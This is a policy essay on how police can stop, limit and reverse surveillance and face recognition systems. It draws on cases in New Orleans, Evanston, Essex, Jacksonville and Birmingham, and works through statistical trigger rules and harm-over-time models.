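Project NOLA, a non-profit founded by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, runs more than 5,000 cameras on private property in New Orleans. It added live face recognition in 2022, and about 200 of the cameras can now check passers-by against a list of roughly 250 people. An app sent possible matches to police officers' phones, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city* (2025). The city's rules allowed face searches on recorded images in serious investigations but prohibited real-time alerts.

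Reason reports that the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, emailed Project NOLA on 8 April 2025, while The Washington Post was looking into the arrangement. She told the organisation to shut off the automated alerts until she was sure that the app "meets all the requirements of the law and policies", as quoted by Common Dreams.

Her order stopped only the alerts to her officers. The cameras kept scanning faces, and Project NOLA kept running searches for state and federal agencies. In Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans* (2025), Lagarde said that Project NOLA also knew whom the city's police were looking for and sent them "unsolicited" tips when a camera detected one of those people. For the person identified, such a tip is much the same as an alert. Kirkpatrick could have told her officers to ignore the tips too, but she could not switch off the cameras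 because they belonged to somebody else.

Project NOLA could cut off the police much more easily. In September it suspended their remote access to the cameras because the department had given footage of a homicide to a television production company. Officers could still request recordings but not watch live. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reports that Project NOLA restored access after a meeting on 4 November, but the face alerts remained off.

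Kirkpatrick wanted the alerts back and asked the city council to loosen the rules, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The council postponed its vote. In December 2025, eight months after her email, the alerts had not resumed and the city had neither authorised nor clearly banned the arrangement that replaced them.

### Evanston: cameras that came back

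Evanston, Illinois, went further and ended its contract with Flock Safety, which runs a network of some 90,000 number-plate cameras across the United States. A state audit had found that the company gave federal authorities access to Illinois data, contrary to state law. On 26 August 2025 the city deactivated all 19 of its cameras and gave notice that the contract would end on 26 September. Until then, its police could still search plates recorded by other agencies, according to the City of Evanston's *City Deactivates Flock Cameras & Terminates Contract* (2025).

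Flock took down 15 of the 18 fixed cameras by 8 September. About two weeks later it had put them back, apparently without the city's permission. The city sent a cease-and-desist order, and staff covered the cameras with black plastic while they waited for Flock to remove them. Evanston RoundTable's *City covers Flock cameras while waiting for removal* quotes the company as saying that the cameras were inactive and that it had broken no law. The company did not explain why it had reinstalled them. It is therefore uncertain whether the cameras recorded anything, and the city could be sure they weren't recording only by covering them.

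Cameras also stayed active or were reinstalled in other cities that had decided to stop using them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had its 16 cameras deactivated and removed in October 2025, but technicians installed two more in November because nobody had cancelled a work order. The city called this a material breach and ended the contract, according to its *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025). In Eugene, Oregon, at least one of 57 cameras was still active weeks after the city ordered them off. A resident found out by checking an online portal, which showed nearly 8,500 vehicles in the previous 30 days, according to The Record's *Flock cameras remained active in two cities*. Grass Valley, California, found its cameras back in place after its contract ended. TechRadar's *Flock’s controversial cameras were removed from this Californian city over privacy concerns* attributes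 this to one of Flock's automated systems.

Incompetence explains most of this at least as well as defiance does. An uncancelled work order, for example, is a clerical error. But the result for drivers is the same either way, and in each city the supplier controlled the equipment. Flock told the city of Verona, Wisconsin, not to take the cameras down, although emails that 404 Media obtained for *Flock objects to our removing their equipment* show that a Flock employee was not sure the company could disable them remotely.

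A force may also fail to stop a function because it does not know the function is on. Berkeley PAB (2026), the police accountability board of Berkeley, California, reports that police in nearby Mountain View found that Flock had silently enabled a setting that opened their data to federal agencies. A statewide search feature was on for 29 of 30 cameras.

At least 30 American localities turned off their Flock cameras or cancelled their contracts between the start of 2025 and February 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). The failures described here come from only a few of them, and disconnections that go smoothly rarely make the news. A European city with Evanston's problem could expect little help from the AI Act's stop button, because the Commission's guidance leaves number-plate readers off the high-risk list.

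### Essex: a pause over bias

Essex Police, in the east of England, stopped using live face recognition because of possible bias. The public learned of this in March 2026 from an audit by the data protection regulator. The force had not used the system since 26 August 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

The force had commissioned a test by University of Cambridge researchers, in which 188 actors walked past police cameras in Chelmsford. Corsight's software recognised about half of those on the watchlist, and was significantly more likely to recognise Black people on the list than others on it. Wilding and Booth also report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system misidentified six people, four of them Black, although only a quarter of the participants were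 Black. If the errors were unrelated to race, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. This is a reason for concern, but six errors are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Essex suspended use because of a potential risk before anyone had proved it, which is roughly what Article 26(5) would require if Britain were in the EU. It then worked with the supplier on the software, sought further academic assessment and revised its procedures. In March it said it was confident it could start again, and Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026) relayed a BBC report that deployments were about to resume. Nothing obliged other forces to stop, and the government was increasing the number of camera vans from 10 to 50.

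The weak point was publicity, because people the system had flagged before August 2025 had good reason to ask about it but did not learn of the problem for more than six months.

### Alerts already on officers' phones

Suppose a supervisor notices one night that the live cameras are using the wrong watchlist, full of people the police are no longer looking for. She switches the system off, and no new alerts appear. But the alerts from earlier that night are still on officers' phones, and two patrols are on their way to stop somebody.

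After a supervisor stops the system, it can still do harm because officers may act on alerts it has already sent, so it is not yet in a safe state. The average number of these live alerts is the rate at which alerts arrive multiplied by how long each one stays in use. If six arrive an hour and officers lose interest after 30 minutes, about three are live at any moment. If the app keeps each alert on the screen for 24 hours, the average is 144.

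The force must first recall any alerts that are still pending. A withdrawal notice should replace each alert on the officer's phone, as it should have done at Kenwood High School, and patrols already on their way need a radio call. Some withdrawn alerts may concern people who are wanted and dangerous, so the control room should check those by hand against current warrants and resend any that are still valid. Where the law requires deletion, as after a refusal under Article 5(3), the force must recall the alerts before it deletes its records, because afterwards it may no longer know who still has them.

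The second requirement is a named person with the authority to stop the system at any hour. If only the chief can suspend it and she is asleep until eight, the cameras will send another 36 alerts before then. The Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, recommends in *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) that agencies name accountable officials and set out clear ways to escalate problems. INTERPOL and UNICRI similarly want every risk to have an "owner" with authority to respond. Neither recommendation requires that person to be available at all hours. A sensible rule would let any duty supervisor stop the system without permission but require someone more senior to approve the restart, since a mistaken stop loses a few hours of use and is easy to correct.

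Officers also need a manual fallback they have practised. When the cameras are off, someone has to decide which wanted people to prioritise that night, find their photographs and brief the patrols. Staff who last did this three years ago will be slow, and a supervisor who expects chaos will hesitate to stop the system. Running one shift a month without the system would keep staff in practice and give the force some idea of how much the system contributes.

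The supervisor had a switch, but police in Eugene and Verona had to ask the supplier to turn their systems off. The contract should therefore specify how disconnection works. It should give the force its own way to switch off collection and set a deadline, in hours, for anything that only the supplier can do. It should also cancel all outstanding work orders on the day of the notice and allow the city to cover or remove the equipment if the supplier is late. The supplier should have to hand over logs showing when each device last recorded something, so that nobody has to rely on the supplier's word or on a resident checking online.

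The Council on Criminal Justice's checklist for contracts includes a right to terminate for convenience, poor performance or concerns about rights, and limits on how long the supplier keeps data. These terms are useful, but termination is the slowest way to stop a system. The framework also recommends that agencies be able to freeze a system, but only if it combines substantial risk with high complexity. Simple systems need this just as much, because the trouble in Evanston was about who controlled the cameras, not how complex the software was.

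The contract also determines what the supplier keeps. Berkeley's oversight board found that the city's agreement with Flock gave the company a perpetual licence to keep anonymised material derived from the city's data, even after the contract ended. College of Policing's *Scoping, risk and commissioning* (2025) warns forces that the more ready-made a tool is, the less able they will be to modify it if a problem such as bias appears. A small town buying from a national supplier may not get all the terms it wants, but it can ask for them before it signs, when it has the most leverage.

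### The danger of switching off

Police chiefs object that a stop can put victims in danger. While the alerts are off, a man wanted for rape can walk past a camera that would otherwise have triggered one. "We have seen the benefit of a real-time immediate alert," Kirkpatrick told councillors, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. Schirm's local television report *Face value* (2025) credited the New Orleans system with helping to track fugitives and prevent violence.

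Stopping a face recognition system means losing some arrests, and figures from London suggest how many. The Home Office says live face recognition there led to more than 1,300 arrests between January 2024 and September 2025, including for rape and domestic abuse. That is about two a day, so turning the cameras off for two weeks would mean losing around 30 arrests, though officers would probably make some of those anyway. In the Essex test the system missed about half of the people on the list, and the police already depend on other methods to find people it misses.

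Whether a stop is worth this price depends on what the fault is doing in the meantime. Let *h* be the harm that the faulty system does each day, *b* the benefit it brings each day, and *r* the share of that benefit that the police can preserve while the system is wholly or partly off. Stopping is better when

*h* > *b*(1 − *r*).

Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, and an unlawful system has to stop whatever their values. But the formula shows why preparation matters. If a practised fallback preserves half the benefit, a fault needs to do only half as much harm as it otherwise would to justify a stop.

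A partial stop also raises *r*. If one camera is faulty, the force can turn off that camera. If the errors come from entries for minor offences, it can remove those and keep looking for violent suspects, with an officer checking every match against the warrant. A partial stop would not have helped in New Orleans, where the live alerts were the legal problem, or in Essex, where the suspected bias was in the software and so would have affected every van.

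A partial stop is safe only if somebody knows where the fault is. Otherwise, the police should turn everything off and bring back the parts that pass a test. Police in Richmond, California, shut down their number-plate camera system in October 2025 after finding that a national search feature had been running in the background. According to Grandview Independent's *Richmond's Flock cameras back online after months-long shutdown* (2026), when they restarted the system months later, technicians checked each camera's batteries and firmware before bringing it back. But the fault that caused the shutdown was in the sharing settings, and testing the cameras alone would not necessarily reveal it.

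## When a system should stop itself

The stops described so far depended on somebody noticing a problem. In an *automatic stop*, the software itself continuously measures a *signal* and, when the signal reaches a set value (the *trigger*), carries out a *response* that the police chose in advance. Software that only displays a warning is an alarm, because the system keeps running until someone decides to halt it.

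| Problem | Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many false alerts | False alerts so far in the deployment | The sixth | Withhold further alerts and call the commander |
| Poor images | Share of faces too dark or blurred to compare | Half, over ten minutes | Turn off that camera's alerts |
| Expired watchlist or authorisation | The clock | The end of the approved period | Stop comparing faces |
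| Wrong place or purpose | The van's position and the type of watchlist | Anything the authorisation doesn't cover | Refuse to run |
| Drone out of contact | Time since the last signal from the pilot | A few seconds | Hover, then fly back or land |

The triggers in the table are only illustrations. Software can measure time and position more easily than purpose. It can reject a watchlist that nobody has approved for the operation, but it can't detect whether an officer is looking at an alert to work on a case or out of curiosity about a neighbour.

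When a drone loses its control link, the pilot can no longer stop it, so it has to follow instructions stored on board. A typical setting makes it hover briefly in case the signal returns, then fly back to its launch point or land where it is. The pilot needs to choose between returning and landing before each flight, because a straight route home at 30 metres is fine over fields but not among tower blocks. Any software that is following a suspect should stop following them at once, since nobody can override it.

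### Limits that people enforce

British procedures for live facial recognition set several limits like those in the table, but mostly rely on people to enforce them. Image quality is the main exception. Under Devon & Cornwall Police's *Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), the software checks features such as the distance between the eyes and the tilt of the face, and rejects watchlist pictures whose quality is too low. It also skips passers-by whose faces aren't clear enough. Both checks reject individual images but don't stop the system. If bad light makes most faces unusable, the Silver Commander, who has tactical command of the deployment, has to notice and decide whether to suspend it.

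The same policy accepts up to one false alert per 1,000 faces. Sussex Police's *Standard Operating Procedure for the Overt Operational Deployment of Live Facial Recognition* (2025), which also covers Surrey, uses the same figure, as does the Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), which governs immigration enforcement at UK ports. None of the three documents requires an automatic stop if the rate goes higher. They let the Silver Commander suspend or end a deployment at any time, but don't set a threshold at which the commander must do so.

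NAIAC's *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024), a draft checklist from a subcommittee that advises the White House, has a similar gap. It includes deciding beforehand which errors police will measure and how long a trial will last, but not how many errors would end the trial early.

Expiry rules are more precise. Sussex and the Home Office both forbid staff to load a watchlist more than 24 hours before a deployment starts, but this doesn't limit how old the list may get once the cameras are on. Sussex says the rule keeps the list accurate during deployments longer than 24 hours, but it can't do that unless someone refreshes the list. Without a refresh, a man who surrenders to the police on the first day could set off an alert on the second. Software that disabled every list 24 hours after loading would prevent this.

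Authorisations also expire. The Home Office allows each one to cover up to three days, after which staff must apply again. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) allows an inspector to authorise a deployment in an emergency. Someone must then tell a superintendent as soon as reasonably practicable, and the superintendent must continue, change or stop it. But if nobody reaches the superintendent, the cameras stay on. If an emergency authorisation lapsed after, say, two hours, the cameras would go off unless a superintendent decided to keep them on.

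Limits on place and purpose depend on officers obeying them. The Home Office confines its deployments to ports, and Sussex's authorising officer must define the location, date, time and duration. Sussex requires further authorisation for any purpose added later. Sussex's camera vans carry number-plate readers, which officers must leave off during a face recognition deployment. Software could enforce this rule by preventing one system from starting while the other is running.

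### Choosing the limit

Suppose a force expects one false alert per 10,000 faces and scans 20,000 faces in a deployment. It will get two false alerts on average, but by chance some deployments will have none and others four or five. If false alerts occur independently, their number follows the Poisson distribution. With a mean of *λ*, the probability of exactly *k* false alerts is

P(*k*) = *e*^(−*λ*) *λ*^*k* / *k*!

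The chance that a healthy system (*λ* = 2) makes six or more errors is 1 minus the combined probability of zero to five, or about 1.7%. If a fault makes errors four times as frequent (*λ* = 8), the chance is about 81%. The last column below is calculated as if one deployment in 100 had such a fault.

| Stop at | Healthy deployments halted | Faulty deployments halted | Share of stops with a real fault |
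|---|---|---|---|
| 4 false alerts | 14.3% | 95.8% | 6% |
| 6 false alerts | 1.7% | 80.9% | 33% |
| 8 false alerts | 0.1% | 54.7% | 83% |

A force with 200 deployments a year would have about 28 needless stops a year with a limit of 4, about three with a limit of 6, and perhaps one every five years with a limit of 8. But with a limit of 8, nearly half of the faulty deployments would run to the end.

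Even a well-chosen limit can act late. At four times the normal error rate, the sixth false alert, which triggers the halt, would come after 15,000 faces on average. By then most of the deployment is over, and officers may have stopped several innocent people. The rule works much faster when the fault is severe. If someone loads the wrong list and the cameras produce 50 false alerts an hour, the rule halts the system in about seven minutes.

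The calculation also needs a realistic expected rate of false alerts. Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports that laboratory tests suggested the Metropolitan Police would get about one false alert per 6,000 faces at a threshold of 0.6. A system working normally at that rate would exceed a limit of 6 in about 12% of deployments of 20,000 faces. But Reuters reports that the force had ten false alerts from more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025, or about one in 300,000. The force now uses a stricter minimum threshold of 0.64, which may explain part of the difference.

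When the error rate is one in 300,000, a tolerance of one in 1,000 is useless as a trigger, because errors could become 100 times as common and remain well within it. Devon & Cornwall Police, who also use 0.64, acknowledge that the software has performed significantly better than the tolerance requires. A tolerance can help a force decide whether a tool is good enough to use, but a trigger has to detect a change from the tool's normal behaviour.

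A very low error rate also makes a rise hard to detect in a single deployment. A deployment of 20,000 faces would produce only 0.07 false alerts on average, and would usually produce none even if the error rate rose fourfold. Even a limit of two false alerts would detect that rise only 3% of the time. The force could instead count false alerts over 600,000 faces, for which the expected number is again two and the figures in the table apply. At 3 million faces a year, that would take about ten weeks.

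Forces can't simply copy each other's limits either. Reuters puts London's watchlist at about 17,000 people, while the British Transport Police expect theirs to have several hundred to a few thousand. A limit that suits London would probably be too lenient for the shorter railway list.

### What the count misses

The rule counts only the errors that staff record. The College of Policing's *Terminology* distinguishes a *false alert*, which the operator judges to be wrong without anyone approaching the person, from a *confirmed false alert*, which officers discover by speaking to the person. An operator who accepts a wrong alert and then loses the person in the crowd records neither. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, says its observers in London saw people trigger alerts and walk on without being stopped, and that the police sometimes recorded these matches as true. If staff recorded only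 half of the false alerts, the average count in a faulty deployment would fall from 8 to 4, and a limit of 6 would catch about 21% of such deployments instead of 81%.

Forces should also count the false alerts that operators dismiss. Devon & Cornwall's policy includes these in its "system rate" but leaves them out of a separate "operational rate". A trigger based on the operational rate would respond more slowly to a faulty system when operators were good at spotting false alerts, because the alerts they dismissed would not be counted.

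A count of false alerts does not include missed matches, so a camera that never raised an alert would have a perfect record. The single false alert in the British Transport Police pilot would not trigger any sensible limit, and nobody can tell from the results whether the cameras missed wanted people or no wanted people passed them. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* explains that only a *Blue Watchlist* can measure missed matches. The force puts known people, such as its own staff, on a list and has them walk past the cameras.

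This test could also have a trigger. Suppose the system normally recognises 90% of listed people, and ten officers walk past it at the start of a shift. A rule that halts the system if it recognises six or fewer of them would stop a normally working system about 1.3% of the time. If recognition had fallen to 50%, about the level the Cambridge researchers found in Essex, the rule would stop the system about 83% of the time. The test takes a few minutes and can detect the problem before it affects a member of the public.

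A limit on total false alerts can miss a fault that affects only a small group. If 1,000 of the 20,000 passers-by belong to one ethnic group, a healthy system will produce an average of 0.1 false alerts for them and 1.9 for everyone else. A fault that makes errors ten times as common for that group raises the average total from 2 to 2.9, and the limit of 6 halts the system only about 7% of the time. A separate limit of two false alerts within the group would catch the fault about 26% of the time, while halting a healthy system in about 0.5% of deployments. This is an improvement, but it would still miss the fault most of the time, and each additional group the force monitors adds needless stops.

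Police also need to know the racial makeup of the people scanned to judge whether an imbalance in false alerts could be due to chance. BBC News reported that eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved Black people, and that the force said the imbalance was not statistically significant and rested on a very small sample. If half of the people scanned had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more such alerts about 5% of the time, but if 30% had been, the figure would be about 0.2%. Sussex Police records the perceived race of people who trigger alerts, which gives the number of errors for each group but not the number of people scanned in each.

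### Why searches need different triggers

Counting errors suits live alerts because officers often find out within minutes whether an alert was right. A mistake in an investigative search may not surface until months later. Angela Lipps's case lasted more than six months after it reached the prosecutor. A force running 20 searches a week would have run more than 500 others in that time, before it counted the first error.

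It is also unclear what to count as an error. A search that returns 20 candidates gives at least 19 wrong names even when it works perfectly, so the error that matters is when a detective picks a wrong name. If the detective then finds no other evidence and drops the lead, he may never learn whether it was wrong.

Triggers that act on the request are more useful here than an error count because they act before a wrong name reaches a detective. The software could reject a picture below a minimum quality, a request without a case number, or a request for an offence that the force's policy excludes. It could also block further searches by an officer who has not recorded the results of their last ten. These rules would not have stopped the search that named Lipps if, as the police chief said, it used a clear photograph from a fake identity card.

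### Nuisance stops and restarts

A *nuisance stop* happens when the rule halts a system that is working properly. With a limit of 6 and a fault in one deployment out of 100, two stops in three are nuisance stops. Staff who restart immediately without checking will therefore usually be right, and each uneventful restart makes them less likely to check next time. If they always restart, the rule provides no protection beyond a short pause.

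The Poisson figures for nuisance stops are probably too low, because false alerts are not fully independent. A few people can cause most of them, as happened in the National Physical Laboratory's test. A stallholder who resembles a wanted man could trigger six alerts in a morning by walking past the camera to fetch stock. A stop rule should therefore count the people who trigger false alerts rather than the alerts themselves, as the College of Policing does when it defines the false alert rate.

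A higher limit also reduces nuisance stops, but it lets more faults through. A better remedy is to make the restart depend on what caused the stop. If the watchlist has expired, an operator can load a current one and carry on. If the van has left the approved area, the crew need to return or get a new authorisation. After too many false alerts, somebody should look at each one, check that the right list is loaded and repeat the Blue Watchlist test. British Transport Police engineers record the system's calibration before each deployment, at intervals during it and after any change, so the person checking could also compare the current settings with the last ones that worked.

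If the system restarts unchanged after a first stop and exceeds the limit of 6 again in the next deployment, the chance of a real fault rises from 33% to about 96%, assuming faults persist and healthy deployments are independent. So one supervisor's check might be enough after the first stop, but after a second in a row the system should stay off until engineers have found the cause.

The choice of who may approve a restart should depend partly on independence. Sussex Police give the Silver Commander absolute authority to suspend a deployment but do not say who may resume it. The commander on the day has a van, a dozen officers and a target list waiting, so he is badly placed to judge whether a fault is serious. The authorising officer, a superintendent or above, would be a better choice. In Devon & Cornwall the same person can hold both roles, and another superintendent should then decide.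 Whoever approves the restart should record what they checked and when, and a restart logged 20 seconds after a stop means that nobody checked anything.

### The commander and the rule

An automatic stop takes effect as soon as the count reaches the limit, while a human stop takes longer, partly because staff have to report the problem up the chain of command. In the British Transport Police, the operator reports concerns about the system to a Bronze Commander, who passes them to a Silver Commander if required. Commanders also review deployments at intervals, and a fault that begins just after one review may last until the next.

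People judge context better than an automatic rule does. A commander would recognise the stallholder after his second alert, and could stop the cameras after a single false one if officers had drawn weapons on a child. A rule that only counts false alerts would treat that error the same as one the operator dismissed in five seconds. The commander may also know that the cameras are looking for a man who has just threatened to kill someone nearby, and could then keep them on but require two officers to check every alert, if the force had planned for this beforehand.

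An automatic rule also changes who is responsible for stopping the system. A commander who makes the decision himself may hesitate, because he has to explain it if he keeps a faulty system running or if he stops a useful one and loses an arrest. With an automatic rule, the main decision belongs to whoever set the limit, weeks earlier and under less pressure, and the force can publish the limit in advance. However, the commander may treat every count below the limit as proof that the system is working properly. The force should state in its procedure that the limit is the latest point at which the system stops, and that the commander remains answerable for not stopping it sooner.

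## What it means for a wrong decision to be reversible

A rule that halts the cameras after six false alerts comes too late for people whom officers have already stopped. For them, it matters whether the police can undo what they did. *Reversibility* is the degree to which someone can undo a decision's effects. It depends on whether anyone can undo them, how much that would cost, and how long it would take. Cost and delay matter because an effect that a court could undo in principle may be permanent in practice. For example, a man who loses his job might win it back after two years of litigation, but he has to pay rent in the meantime.

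People often call a wrong decision "reversed" when the authorities have only withdrawn it. *Withdrawal* cancels the decision, as when a prosecutor drops a charge. *Restoration* returns the person to the position he would have been in without the error, for example in his old job. *Compensation* gives him something else, usually money, for what cannot be restored. A prosecutor can withdraw a charge with a single document, but restoration usually depends on employers, landlords and family courts, who made their own decisions while the charge stood and may be unable to undo them.

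### Jalil Richardson's 86 days

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he had met in a supermarket car park, learned that it was stolen and told the sheriff's office. Investigators ran a face search on the surveillance footage, and the software returned Jalil Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, as an 85% match. A Charlotte television report, *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*, says the search also involved a fake Georgia identity card. Richardson spent 33 days in custody in North Carolina and then another 53 in Florida, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*.

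The sheriff's office denies that the match was the deciding factor. It told Action News Jax that the buyer and his brother, who had each spent about half an hour with the seller, both picked Richardson out of a line-up, and that a judge found probable cause. As explained earlier, line-ups built around a face match are weaker evidence than they look. Prosecutors dropped the case after Richardson's lawyer produced timesheets showing he was at work in North Carolina at the time of the sale.

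Richardson says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children because of the arrest. The table roughly answers the three questions for a wrongful identification like his.

| Effect | Can anyone undo it? | Cost | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records, such as the arrest report and mugshot | Mostly, if everyone who holds a copy corrects it | Staff time, sometimes a lawyer | Weeks to years |
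| Legal status, such as a warrant, a charge or custody | Yes | Very little | Within days of the decision to do it |
| Property and work | Partly, since a new job or home may be worse than the old one | Lost wages, deposits, moving costs | Months |
| Family | Partly, since a court can return custody but not the missed months | Legal fees and another hearing | Months or longer |
| Time and bodily safety | No | No sum is enough | Never |

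When prosecutors dropped the case, they corrected Richardson's legal status, which was the easiest thing to correct. His employer had no duty to find out that the case had been dropped or to take him back.

Harm can also continue after a person leaves jail. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes the case of a supermarket assistant manager. A sex offender had used the manager's Facebook photographs on a dating app. The sheriff's office ran the photographs through a face search, identified the manager and arrested him for the offender's crime. He got bail, but a court ordered him to live apart from his children, including a baby. He says he will never get away from the arrest. The news organisation that interviewed him withheld his name to avoid making it harder for him to find work.

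### Two official scales

Canada requires federal departments to score automated decision systems before using them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* places each system on one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. An older edition distinguished the levels by reversibility and expected duration, with little-impact decisions described as "reversible and brief" and very-high-impact decisions as "irreversible and perpetual". In the May 2026 edition, reversibility and duration are instead two of several factors, along with the setting in which the system operates and the risk attached to its data.

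Answers about reversibility probably carry little weight in the score. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists four: reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse and irreversible. A separate question covers duration, with answers from brief to perpetual. In at least one published assessment, "reversible" scored one point. If "irreversible" scores four, changing the answer from "reversible" to "irreversible" adds 3 points out of a possible 169. This is less than 2% of the maximum, while each impact level covers about 25%.

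The Royal Canadian Mounted Police's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers Griffeye, software that sorts seized images and videos to help investigators find child sexual abuse. Canada's federal police, who wanted to use the software, completed the assessment themselves. They rated its impacts reversible and brief on the grounds that a human operator makes the final decision. But having a human make the decision doesn't mean that anyone can undo the result. Elsewhere in the form, the police note that an average case contains more than 3 million files and that delay leaves children exposed to further abuse. If the software fails to flag the crucial video, an investigator may not reach it for months, and nobody can undo what happens to the child in the meantime. The software may well shorten such delays overall, which is a good reason to use it, but that doesn't make its errors reversible.

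The questionnaire from INTERPOL and UNICRI combines severity and recovery in its five-point impact score. Recovery from a "moderate" harm (3) is relatively straightforward, recovery from a "severe" one (4) could be difficult, costly or slow, and recovery from a "catastrophic" one (5) may be impossible. The two organisations' examples of harm include lost jobs and disrupted families, and what Richardson describes would score at least 4. The combined score doesn't suit effects that are small but permanent. Shaun Thompson can't get back the half hour he lost to a false alert in London, but that loss wasn't catastrophic. Canada avoids this problem by asking about severity and recovery separately.

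The international questionnaire does give forces a useful, perhaps unintended, reason to make severe harms milder or easier to recover from, for instance by having someone check an arrested person's alibi on the first day. Forces are supposed to reduce each risk score (impact times likelihood) to "low", meaning 3 or less. A severe harm scores at least 4 however unlikely it is, so making it less likely is not enough.

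Both scales also give a whole system a single rating, even though the same wrongful arrest may be mostly reversible after an hour and mostly irreversible after three months.

### How harm grows until someone corrects the error

A simple model separates the harm that a wrong decision does immediately from the harm that builds up afterwards. Let *A* be the immediate harm, *g* the harm added each day and *t* the number of days until someone corrects the error. Then

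total harm = *A* + *gt*.

Restoration and compensation can make good some of this. If they make good a share *a* of the immediate harm and a share *b* of the rest,

remaining harm = (1 − *a*)*A* + (1 − *b*)*gt*.

Let one unit be the harm of a day in jail, so *g* = 1. Suppose that the shock and humiliation of a public arrest are as bad as two days in jail (*A* = 2), and that the authorities can make up for half of the immediate harm and a quarter of the rest.

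| Corrected after | Immediate harm | Harm that builds up | Total | Made good | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 | 0.007 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 day | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 86 days | 2 | 86 | 88 | 22.5 | 65.5 |

When the error lasts ten minutes, almost all of the remaining harm is immediate, so correcting it in five minutes would hardly help, and only a check before the arrest would make much difference. When the error lasts 86 days, more than 98% of the remaining harm has built up over time. Checking Richardson's timesheets on day 33, before Florida took custody of him, would have left about 26 units of remaining harm instead of 65.5.

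A steady rate is probably too optimistic, because losses tend to come in jumps. An employer may hold a job open for a week but not for a month, and a landlord may wait for one missed payment but not three. Suppose that harm grows by one unit a day, and that a prisoner also loses his job on day 10, which adds 30 units, and his home on day 60, which adds 60. Correcting the error on day 9 instead of day 11 avoids 32 units of harm, but correcting it on day 38 instead of day 40 avoids only 2. The police should therefore check alibis in the first few days after an arrest, if they haven't done so before it.

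The harm also keeps growing until the correction reaches everyone who is acting on the error. It kept growing for the supermarket manager after he got bail, because he could not live with his children.

### A stop at gunpoint

The police who handcuffed Taki Allen at Kenwood High School quickly realised their mistake. The immediate harm was still large, because officers had drawn their guns and might have fired. Under the model, the error might appear minor because *t* was close to zero.

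The stop looks more reversible in hindsight than it was at the time, because nobody fired. Suppose a force makes 50 mistaken armed stops a year, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of ending in a shooting. The force then has about a 1% chance of shooting an innocent person each year. It could easily go decades without such a shooting and conclude that its mistakes are harmless, but a country with 200 such forces would average two a year. Any judgment about reversibility has to include what could have happened, so the check should come before the officers draw their guns.

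### A ban that nobody could lift after the match

Withdrawing a decision can also become pointless once the event it concerns has passed. On 16 October 2025 the safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, a local body that considers the risks of public events, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. It relied on advice from West Midlands Police. The force's written risk report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*. The false reference came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot.

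For three weeks the group could still have reversed its decision. The Prime Minister and the Home Secretary objected on the day it was made, the government offered resources so that all fans could attend the match, and a second meeting followed on 24 October, according to the Home Secretary's later statement to Parliament, printed in Westminster Brief's *West Midlands Police*. Anyone with a list of past fixtures could have found the false match in minutes.

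On 27 November, three weeks after the game, the government requested a rapid review of the force's intelligence, according to HMICFRS's *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the police inspectorate for England and Wales. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the invented match came from a Google search and denied that the force had used AI. He corrected this in January 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). The inspectors found seven other inaccuracies, including an overstated number of Dutch police officers at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, so correcting the AI's error alone might not have changed the decision.

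Once the match had been played, withdrawing the ban could no longer let the supporters attend. The Home Affairs Committee, a group of MPs that held its own inquiry, lists a peer review by the national football policing unit as well as the inspectorate's review. Guildford stepped down, and the force apologised and met local representatives to rebuild public confidence, according to Rayo's *West Midlands Police respond to Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban report*. These steps may prevent a repetition.

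The chief inspector's criticism was partly about reversibility. He said the force had concentrated on short-term disorder and local community relations, and "lacked the necessary foresight to recognise the long-term, global consequences" (quoted in The National, 2026). In the model's terms, the harm was fairly small until kick-off and then jumped. Someone should finish checking the evidence well before a deadline like this. The meeting on 24 October, 13 days before the match, was an obvious opportunity to do so.

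### When the wrong decision is to do nothing

Suppose a woman reports threats from her former partner, the software gives her case a low risk score, and the police send nobody. An officer can enter a new score in seconds, but if the man attacks her first, the correction comes too late to protect her. If the score is too high instead, the police may make an unnecessary visit that is over within an hour.

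If the police don't visit, they may not learn that the score was wrong until the attack, so the delay before a second review can matter more than anything they do afterwards. If 20 of 1,000 low scores are wrongly low, and each of those 20 women has a 10% chance of a serious assault over the next 30 days, there will be two assaults on average. If the risk is spread evenly over the month, and officers review every low score on day 7 and protect the women they find, they prevent about 1.5 assaults. A review on day 21 prevents only about 0.6. These numbers are invented and assume perfect reviewers, but even a mediocre review in the first week could prevent more assaults than an excellent one in the fourth.

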